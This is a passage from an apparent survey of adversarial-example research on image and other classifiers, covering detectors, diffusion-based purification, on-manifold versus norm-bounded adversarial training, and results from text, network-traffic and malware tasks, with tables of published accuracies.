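Without a detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels. With a detector, the attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, handle this by adding a second penalty to their earlier attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

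Here ℓ penalises images that do not receive the chosen wrong label, and ℓ₂ penalises images that the detector would reject. For kernel density, ℓ₂ is max(0, −log KDE(x′) − ε), where ε is the median of −log KDE on the training images. ℓ₂ therefore reaches zero only when the adversarial image's estimated density is at least as high as that of half the training images.

Having to evade a detector can lengthen the smallest perturbation but cannot shorten it. In the earlier line example, where the classifier's score is x₁ + 10x₂, the smallest perturbation from (2, 0) has length 0.2, nearly all of it in x₂. A detector that rejects any input with x₂ more than 0.15 from zero would catch it, but the attacker can still reach the boundary at (1.5, −0.15), 0.52 away. If the detector's limit is 0.05, the nearest boundary point it accepts is (0.5, −0.05), 1.5 away. Only a limit of zero removes every adversarial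 example, and that would also reject real inputs with any noise in x₂.

A detector therefore helps if no adversarial examples remain, or if those that remain are so far from the original input that people would notice the change. How much further away they are has to be measured for each detector.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first attacked only the classifier, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, with full knowledge of both.

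| Detector | Dataset | Detection when the attacker is unaware of it | Average L2 perturbation, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| Disagreement between random versions of the classifier | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 and 3.68 |

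The informed attack succeeded on every image against the first two detectors. The third detector had caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks such as FGSM, so even its 81% detection rate depended on which attack the defender tested.

Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes images by their main directions of variation. On MNIST, adversarial digits differed from real ones along the directions where real digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in real digits but which the attack had made slightly positive. The perturbations had left the range of the data, but an attacker can avoid this by not changing images along those low-variation directions. On CIFAR-10, the same analysis showed no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

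Kernel density also worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it raised the average perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, which people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack ignored the detector. This is probably because an attack fools a classifier by giving the image hidden features like those of the wrong class, and the detector measures density in those same features.

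The most effective detector on CIFAR-10 ran the classifier 30 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, and rejected the input if the predictions varied too much. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 examples from an attack unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed, with 60% of examples still detected, because the uncertainty score gave gradient descent a poorly scaled objective. They then optimised the image to fool many random versions of the network at once, which fooled the defence 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations became about five times larger but remained imperceptible.

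Attackers do not always need to know the detector's exact parameters. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker only 5% of the MNIST training data to build a substitute kernel density detector, while the defender used the other 95%. The attack still worked with perturbations of the same size.

### How false alarms add up

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the share of attacks that a detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. Even if a detector catches nearly every attack at that rate, most of its alarms can be false when attacks are rare.

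Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The hidden-layer detector in the table detects 81% of adversarial examples but has a 28% false-alarm rate, so only about one in 350 of its alarms would be correct. These figures assume that attackers ignore the detector. If they adapt to it, there are fewer correct alarms and just as many false ones.

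### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time is unlimited, a detector can withstand worst-case perturbations at most twice as large as those a classifier can withstand.

Tramèr calls a detector robust for an image at distance ε if it labels the unmodified image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε. From such a detector, he constructs a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

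1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return the label it gives.
2. If it rejects the input, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose ε is 2 and the original image is at 0 on a line. An attacker moves it to 0.9, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then searches from −0.1 to 1.9 for an image the detector accepts. This range contains the original, which the detector accepts, so the search will succeed. Every point in the range is also within 2 of the original, so a robust detector cannot accept any of them with a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

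Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. Neither construction is practical for a deep network, because each needs an exhaustive search around the input.

Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims about detectors are plausible. He compares the robust accuracy claimed for a detector at ε with the best robust accuracy that known classifiers achieve at ε/2.

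| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at ε/2, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier of Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 26/255 | At least 80% | 44% |

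Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Most of those claims came from tests with fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats these tests as estimates of the worst case, though some may not have been meant that way. One detector was tested against an adaptive attack, and its claimed result was still 74% on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9. That is further than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attack could succeed by replacing the digit with a different one.

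Results for certified defences, whose robustness figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier had robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not rule out a robust detector. If unlimited computation at test time made robust classification much easier, a strong detector would imply nothing surprising. Tramèr thinks computation is unlikely to help that much because robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power, but he does not prove it. The theorem also does not address how well a detector catches attackers who do not know about it.

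The result also requires a true distance, for which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not meet this requirement. The result does not apply to an image built from a random latent code either, since there is no original image from which to measure ε.

### Moving inputs back to the manifold

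Defense-GAN searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to the input and gives that image to the classifier. PixelDefend can also purify an image by slightly changing pixels to make the image more probable under its model. Both can damage ordinary images. For example, Defense-GAN can damage a seven with a crossbar if its GAN cannot generate one.

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) attribute the weakness of earlier purifiers partly to GANs failing to generate some kinds of images and some other models producing poor ones. Their method, DiffPure, adds noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. The defender chooses the time t* at which to stop adding noise. By then, the forward process described earlier has multiplied the image by √ᾱ and the noise by √(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ is smaller for a later t*. Nie and colleagues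 prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images cannot grow as noise is added. But too much noise erases the object, so the best t* removes the perturbation while leaving enough of the image to identify its class.

The theorem does not show that the difference is small at the chosen t*. Suppose ᾱ is 0.9, and a CIFAR-10 image has a perturbation of 8/255 in each of its 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the size of the perturbation. But the perturbation adds up across all the values, so the noisy clean and adversarial images still differ by about five standard deviations on average along the direction of the perturbation. Noise alone therefore does not hide the perturbation, and the defence also depends on how the denoiser responds to it.

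An attacker targets a purifier by treating it and the classifier as one network. This is difficult with a diffusion model because backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradient on each run. Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. They used these gradients with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10.

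### What better gradients did to DiffPure

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method gave less effective attacks than direct backpropagation because it relies on an imperfect numerical solver. When they lacked the memory to backpropagate through the full purification process, they attacked a version that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They also averaged the gradient over several random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

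DiffPure's measured accuracy varied widely between attacks with the same L-infinity limit of 8/255. Accuracy was 81.45% under backward pass differentiable approximation, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple substitute, and 74.38% under PGD with EOT and adjoint gradients. When the gradients came from a shortened version of the purification process, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, which is less suitable for randomised defences, and 46.84% under PGD with EOT.

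Other researchers also measured lower figures. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on purifiers unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name, gives 46.88%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives 55.96%. It computes exact gradients through the whole process and recalculates intermediate results to save memory. The table compares CIFAR-10 results from the original papers or weaker attacks with those from stronger attacks. GDMP and ADP are two other purifiers based on diffusion or a closely related process, and DISCO is a purifier that uses neither.

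| Defence | Original claim or weaker attack | Stronger attack | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 55.96% | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.88% | *DiffAttack* |
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | 90.10% | 40.97% | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* |
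| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% | Lee and Kim |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% | Lee and Kim |

The lower figures for the same defence still differ, probably because the attacks and settings differ. All are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further. DiffPure retains some robustness in these tests, but it loses its advantage over the best defences without a diffusion model, which *DiffAttack* puts at about 65% for the same limit. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a new purifier, still found the existing adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

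Randomness creates another problem, because an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose DiffPure's random noise leads to a wrong label 30% of the time for a particular image. A single test would usually count that image as correctly classified, but the chance of at least one error is 83% after five submissions and 97% after ten. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once therefore underestimates the risk. They also argue that averaging gradients over all the random runs can weaken an attack, so their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. The extra risk is smaller in a system that limits repeated submissions.

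Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, question whether purification returns an attacked image to the natural manifold. They prove that gradient attacks on the combined purifier and classifier effectively target the diffusion model, so its outputs follow an adversarial distribution. The diffusion model is also a neural network, and an attacker can steer it towards an image that the classifier will mislabel. *DiffBreak* reports that diffusion-based purification "collapses" when the evaluation accounts for both its randomness and repeated submissions.

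### Detecting and cleaning generated examples

Detectors that measure distance from the manifold are less likely to catch an image from a generative model. If the defender's model resembles the attacker's, the image will have a low reconstruction error and may have a high likelihood. The attacker can also search for probable codes directly, as Kotuliak and colleagues did to make their adversarial logos look natural. Their attack penalizes improbable codes, much as Carlini and Wagner's penalizes perturbations with a large ℓ₂ norm.

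Li and colleagues argue that when a defence trains a generative model separately from the classifier, the two networks may learn very different features. In that case, the generative model cannot detect an attack that stays on the manifold and exploits the classifier's mistakes.

A detector could instead check the image and its predicted label together. A clear picture of a cat is probable as an image but improbable as a picture of a dog, so the detector would reject it if the classifier labeled it "dog". This could catch on-manifold examples that an ordinary density test would miss, but it requires an accurate probability model for every class. Such a model would already be an accurate classifier, because it could be used to choose the class that makes the image most probable.

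The fully generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tried on all of CIFAR-10 had an accuracy below 50% on unmodified images, so the researchers tested these classifiers on a two-class version with only aeroplanes and frogs. In their main experiments, they also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the results do not show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

Purification faces a similar difficulty. DiffPure adds a small amount of noise because noise removes small-scale perturbations before it removes large shapes. But a generated example may fool the classifier through the width of a stroke or the outline of a roof. Enough noise to change those features may also change the object's true class, and with less noise DiffPure may return nearly the same image. Diff-PGD poses a more direct problem because its examples have already passed through a denoiser during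 the attack.

Generated examples can still be fragile. Rounding the pixel values restored the original label of many Latent-HSJA images, and Chen and colleagues found that this happened more often with extra queries, which moved the images closer to the originals. ResNet-50's accuracy on the rounded images rose from 37.9% with 360 queries to 45.2% with 7,200. A purifier might also correct such borderline cases, but this would not show that it can correct images the classifier confidently mislabels.

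Some recent purification research includes generated examples. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) tests its defence against both AdvDiff and pixel perturbations. An AdvDiff image's intended class is the label the attacker gives the diffusion model, so accuracy after purification is meaningful only if the image really shows that class. Purifying matching images generated without the attack would also help separate the purifier's effect on the attack from its effect on generated images in general.

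### Looking for traces of the generator

A detector can also look for signs that a generative model made or edited an image, such as unnatural textures or regular pixel patterns. An image on the generator's manifold could still carry such traces, because that manifold only approximates the real one. The defender could therefore use them to catch examples that a density test based on a similar generator would accept.

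The GPT-4o ratings collected by Fazlija and colleagues test this approach directly, though only to a limited extent, and the results varied widely between diffusion attacks. A moderate detection rate would be of little use if attacks were rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 came from ACA, and GPT-4o flagged 61% of these along with the 4% of real photographs that it did not rate as real. Only about 1.5% of the flagged inputs would be attacks.

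A general model such as GPT-4o may miss traces that a specialised detector would find. But any detector of synthetic images would also flag harmless ones, a serious drawback for a service whose users often upload generated or edited pictures. For photographs altered through a latent diffusion model, a useful control is to encode and decode the same photographs without attacking them. If the detector flags both versions equally often, it is detecting traces of the autoencoder rather than of the attack.

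An attacker who knows about the detector can include its score in the search, as Carlini and Wagner did with the detectors they defeated. The test on GPT-4o did not cover this case because the attacks targeted only the image classifier.

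## Does robustness to one kind protect against the other?

Unlike detectors and purifiers, adversarial training changes the classifier. It may protect the classifier only against the kind of adversarial example used in training.

Training against one kind of adversarial example can leave a classifier vulnerable to the other. Suppose the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, the true label is the sign of x₁, and the classifier's score is x₁ − 0.5 + 10x₂. The classifier mislabels real inputs with x₁ between 0 and 0.5, and a step of about 0.15 off the line flips its label for the point (2, 0). Training on small norm-bounded perturbations would shrink the weight on x₂, but would do little to correct the misplaced boundary if few training points lie near it. Training on errors found along the line would move the boundary towards x₁ = 0, but would leave the weight on x₂ at 10 because x₂ is zero at every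 such point.

The two kinds overlap, because a norm-bounded perturbation may also point along the manifold. Training against every perturbation up to size ε therefore covers on-manifold changes within that limit, but a search over latent codes can find much larger ones.

### From norm-bounded training to on-manifold attacks

Song and colleagues had already used a latent search to fool certified and adversarially trained classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested protection in both directions by training classifiers on PGD examples, latent-search examples, or both, and then attacking each classifier with both methods. Their latent search used a VAE whose encoder and decoder also receive the true label. The L-infinity limits on pixel changes were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the limits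 on changes to the latent code were 1 and 0.1, respectively.

| Training examples | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, latent search | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| PGD | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Latent search | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
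| Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the latent search by only about five percentage points on each dataset. Latent training gave no protection against PGD, and accuracy under PGD was slightly lower than after ordinary training. Training on both kinds of example protected against each attack nearly as well as training on that kind alone.

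Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but these figures do not establish that. A limit of 0.1 on changes to a code is not comparable to a limit of 8/255 on changes to pixels, and on MNIST the ordinary classifier did worse under PGD than under the on-manifold attack. They acknowledge that their CIFAR-10 VAE produced blurred images after even small changes to the code. They do not report accuracy on reconstructions from unchanged codes, so blurring may account for some of the errors.

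The MNIST results have a different weakness. After latent training, the classifier scored higher under a one-step latent attack (99.66%) than on unmodified digits (98.63%). The decoder receives the true label, so it probably produces a more typical digit than the original. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the decoder's style.

#### A flat approximation of the manifold

Xiao and colleagues also used a linear approximation of the manifold, to avoid depending on a VAE. For each class, they found the directions in which the training images vary most, the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The attack could change an image only along these directions and within an ordinary L2 limit, so its examples were both norm-bounded and approximately on-manifold. For comparison, they ran the same attack along the directions of least variation.

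An attack restricted to the top 500 of the 3,072 directions reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 12%. An attack along the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%, and one using all directions reduced it to about 5%. The classifier was therefore vulnerable in both sets of directions. But a flat subspace only roughly approximates a curved manifold. The top directions mostly describe broad patches of light and colour, and adding one to a photograph may not produce an image that a camera would record.

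For an adversarially trained classifier, the paper reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks restricted to 1,000 directions of each kind, and concludes that the on-manifold attack was again stronger. However, the sentence with these figures contradicts itself about which attack produced which figure. Both figures are also lower than the 73.22% accuracy that the classifier kept under PGD in all directions. If the attacks had equal limits and were equally thorough, the unrestricted attack would have lowered accuracy at least as much, because it could use any perturbation that a restricted attack found. This test is therefore weak evidence about robust classifiers.

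#### Why norm-bounded training may neglect the manifold

Xiao and colleagues base their explanation on a simple model in which each class follows a normal distribution. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A pixel change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the wide direction but a whole standard deviation in the narrow one, so a norm-bounded attack raises the loss most by moving in the narrow direction. A linear generator scales each step by the standard deviation in that direction, so a change of 0.1 to the latent code moves the image by 0.1 in the wide direction or 0.01 in the narrow one. Both are a tenth of a standard deviation, so the latent attack gains no advantage from moving in the narrow direction.

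Training on the attacked data inflates the model's estimate of the variance. For norm-bounded attacks, the estimate for a direction with variance λ grows by the factor

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where L is a constant that is smaller for stronger attacks. With L = 100, the factor is 1.02 for the wide direction (λ = 1) and 2.62 for the narrow one (λ = 0.01). The model's classifier divides the mean in each direction by the variance, so the weight on the narrow direction falls by 62% and the weight on the wide one by only 2%. For latent attacks, the factor is the same in every direction on the manifold.

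The loss in these theorems measures how improbable an input is under the model, not how often a classifier is wrong. But Xiao and colleagues found a matching pattern in real images. Attacks on PGD-trained networks increased the smallest variances of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, while attacks on latent-trained networks increased the largest.

#### Measuring both kinds of robustness

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, compared the two kinds of robustness across classifiers. For each of three datasets, they trained five small networks, two of them on images with visible Gaussian noise. For each network, they then estimated the average size of the smallest pixel perturbation that caused an error, and the average size of the smallest change to a latent code that did so.

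To avoid improbable codes, their latent search first shrinks a photograph's code towards zero, where the generative model produces more typical images, and then looks for the smallest harmful change from there. The table gives results for a shrinkage of 29%. Both distances are L2 norms divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The LSUN task was to distinguish bedrooms from churches.

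| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA pixel distance | CelebA latent distance | LSUN accuracy | LSUN pixel distance | LSUN latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0757 | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.0682 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0907 | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.0952 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0845 | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.0947 |
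| Gaussian noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0837 | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.0841 |
| Gaussian noise, with augmentation | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0739 | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.0904 |

On CelebA, noise training made the pixel distance about 3.5 times as large and the latent distance 8% smaller. The latent distance instead closely followed ordinary accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues found for their own classifiers. This relationship was weaker on LSUN, where the last network had a much larger latent distance than the first despite similar accuracy. The LSUN validation set had only 600 images, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

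The pixel robustness of the noise-trained networks did not increase the size of the smallest harmful code changes, but it did make those changes alter the pixels more. These networks would therefore score better if the same attacks were measured in pixels.

On MNIST, the two kinds of robustness rose together, but the search needed changes so large that it reached codes the generative model had not been trained on. Buzhinsky and colleagues warn that their networks had only about 300,000 weights and might not behave like larger ones. To save time, they trained with noise instead of PGD, so their results support those of Xiao and colleagues but do not replicate their test.

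### From on-manifold training to norm-bounded attacks

Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold training could reduce test error, but the gain largely disappeared on more complex images when the manifold was learned. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the mismatch between photographs and generator by replacing each photograph with a generated image. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a code into a "style code" w and then into an image g(w), on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they searched for the w that minimized the sum of LPIPS and the average pixel difference between g(w) and the photograph. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, contains 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all exact outputs of g.

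This dataset's manifold is therefore known exactly, although it is StyleGAN's manifold and not that of real photographs. Each image has the label of the photograph it replaced, and the attacks rely on the assumption that a small change to w preserves this label.

Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, looks for two adversarial examples for every training image and minimises the sum of their losses:

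max L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max L(f(g(w + λ)), y)

In both training and testing, the L-infinity limit was 4/255 for the pixel perturbation δ and 0.02 for the code change λ. Each search took five PGD steps in training and 50 in testing.

| Training examples | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attack | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
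| Code attack, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Code attack, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both attacks, five steps each | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

On-manifold training improved accuracy on unmodified images by up to six percentage points but left the model with almost no resistance to pixel attacks. The generator fits this dataset perfectly, so generator error cannot explain the failure. Lin and colleagues attribute it to training without off-manifold images, which fits the line example.

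Training on both kinds lowered accuracy by one percentage point under the pixel attack, compared with pixel training alone, and by seven points under the code attack, compared with five-step code training. Even the best network in the table was wrong on nearly three-quarters of images under the on-manifold attack, although it had trained against that attack with the same limit.

Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet results match this table, except for one number that seems to come from the wrong row. They took their settings from Lin and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence on these images.

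### Attacks absent from training

A real attacker may use neither of the attacks a defender trained against. Lin and colleagues tested their networks on seven other attacks. Each searches for a damaging version of a particular change to the image. The fog and snow attacks imitate weather, the elastic attack warps the image, the Gabor attack adds striped texture, and the JPEG attack alters the image in its compressed form. The other two use L1 and L2 perturbations.

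| Attack | Trained on pixel attacks | Trained on code attacks, five steps | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| Gabor | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| L2 | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| L1 | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

Code training alone did about as well as pixel training against fog and warping, which change an image broadly, but it failed against attacks that add fine texture. Combining the two kinds of training did best in every row. It gained nine points under L2 attacks, even though neither kind used that norm.

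Part of the gain may come from more training, since the combined method generates two adversarial examples per image and pixel training generates one. Lin and colleagues do not compare the combined method with pixel training on twice as many examples. The advantage also depended somewhat on the training method. When they started from TRADES, which penalises a network for changing its prediction between an image and its perturbed version, adding code attacks raised accuracy under fog from 18.14% to 30.64% but slightly lowered it under snow and Gabor attacks.

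They repeated the tests on the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on StyleGAN's manifold. Combined training again beat pixel training under fog (36.25% compared with 23.28%) and L2 attacks (48.42% compared with 39.72%), and again did slightly worse under L-infinity PGD (34.63% compared with 37.32%). The L1 results for all four adversarially trained networks match those on the generated images to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. All the networks had trained on generated images, so this test does not show whether combined training would beat adversarial training on real photographs.

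#### Learning which changes to resist

A defender can also learn a set of changes from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. A conditional VAE learns to produce the altered image from the original x and a code z. The perturbation set for x is then

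S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Every member of the set is therefore a variation on a particular image. An attack searches the set for the member with the highest loss, and adversarial training trains the model on the result.

Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for a good set. It should contain a close approximation of each real altered image, and random draws from it should be reasonably likely to produce such images. A set of every possible image would meet the first criterion but not the second. For lighting changes, the average error between the real altered image and the closest member of the learned set was 0.006, compared with 0.049 for random members. But a set that does well on average can still contain a few bad images, and an attacker looks for the worst one.

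On CIFAR-10, they learned a set from common corruptions of the images. Training on this set improved accuracy on ordinary corruptions, including kinds missing from the pairs, and resistance to adversarially chosen ones. They also trained models that label regions of a scene and certified the models' robustness to lighting changes. Such a certificate covers changes the VAE can produce, so it applies to real lighting only as far as the VAE reproduces it accurately.

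*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norm with a limit on LPIPS and trains classifiers on examples within that limit. The paper reports that this protects against types of attack that were absent from training, and that LPIPS closely approximates the changes people cannot see. The SCOOTER study casts some doubt on the claim about human perception, because LPIPS and similar measures predicted its human ratings poorly. But its participants rated how genuine images looked after much larger changes, so the result does not directly refute the claim. LPIPS could still be a useful training limit if it covers a wider range of small changes than a pixel norm does.

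### Text, network traffic and malware

In domains other than images, many perturbed inputs cannot exist. For example, the features for network traffic might include the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection, and an attack that changes only one of these describes impossible traffic. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training on such unrealistic examples protects against realistic ones. Their realistic attacks obey the rules of a domain instead of searching a generative model, so their comparison is related to the one for images but not identical to it.

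The question matters in practice because the two kinds of attack can take very different amounts of time. AIMED, an attack that modifies working Windows malware and checks in an isolated environment that it still runs, took 45 seconds per example, while PGD on the extracted features took 0.002 seconds.

For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which swaps characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD, and the realistic one was FENCE, which adjusts related features together. The table gives accuracy under a realistic attack.

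| Task | Realistic attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

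PWWS is a fair test for text because neither training method used it. Training with DeepWordBug gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training with TextFooler gave. In the botnet and malware tests, the realistic training examples came from the same attack as the test, which favours realistic training. PGD training still matched realistic training on botnet traffic.

When training on unrealistic examples failed, doing more of it did not help. Extending DeepWordBug training from 5 to 20 passes through the data never made it as effective as TextFooler training, and increasing the number of PGD examples for malware from 1,500 to 6,000 had almost no effect.

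#### Why the answer differed between tasks

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the direction and size of the changes. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They measure size by dividing the length of the change by the distance from the original example to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

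On the botnet data, the average similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris traffic, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The malware attacks had a similarity of only 0.39, and AIMED's changes had a relative size of 42, compared with 0.02 for PGD. The PGD examples used to train the malware classifier were therefore very different from the examples it was later tested on.

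The text results fit this account less well. On the two text datasets that Dyrmishi and colleagues analysed, DeepWordBug and TextFooler made changes of similar size and direction, with similarities of 0.89 and 0.92, yet training on DeepWordBug's examples gave only partial protection against TextFooler. TextFooler's examples were more widely spread in the network's internal representation, by 72% for positive film reviews, so coverage of the possible attacks seems to matter too. Three tasks are too few to separate these causes.

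The classifier in the malware test was a random forest, so the PGD examples had to come from a separate neural network. PGD's failure may partly reflect a poor match between the two models. However, MoEvA2, an evolutionary attack that changes the features without using a gradient, did no better, even when constrained by known rules about the features.

### Generated images as extra training data

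A generator can also help norm-bounded training without making any adversarial examples. It produces extra ordinary labelled images, which adversarial training then perturbs within the usual pixel limit. The extra images help because robust training needs more data than ordinary training. Each one adds a neighbourhood in which the classifier must keep its prediction constant.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues used generators trained only on the original training set and reached a robust accuracy of 66.10% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Even unrealistic images sampled from a Gaussian distribution gave some improvement. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues raised the figure to 70.69% with images from a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained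 on generated images and set a record of 73.71% in 2024, which later work may have passed. They studied how robustness depends on the quality of the generated images, the size of the network and the size of the dataset. The gain of nearly eight points between 2021 and 2024 came from larger networks and longer training as well as better generators.

All these figures measure resistance to norm-bounded attacks. The extra images might also help against on-manifold attacks, since Stutz and colleagues found that those attacks succeeded less often as the training set grew. But a generator cannot supply the kinds of images it fails to produce, and a latent search with a different generator might find errors on those images.

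## How does the contrast carry over to text?

Text consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker cannot change it by an arbitrarily small amount. A pixel's value can change from 0.500 to 0.501, but there are no intermediate values between the words "good" and "great". Classifiers convert words into embeddings, which an attacker with white-box access can shift slightly, but the result usually doesn't match any actual word.

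L0 is the only norm used for images that carries over directly to text, where it counts the changed characters or words. But readers can see even a single change, and it can reverse the true label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. The counterpart of the data manifold is the set of texts that people would plausibly write, which a language model can approximate.

### Using a gradient to rank substitutions

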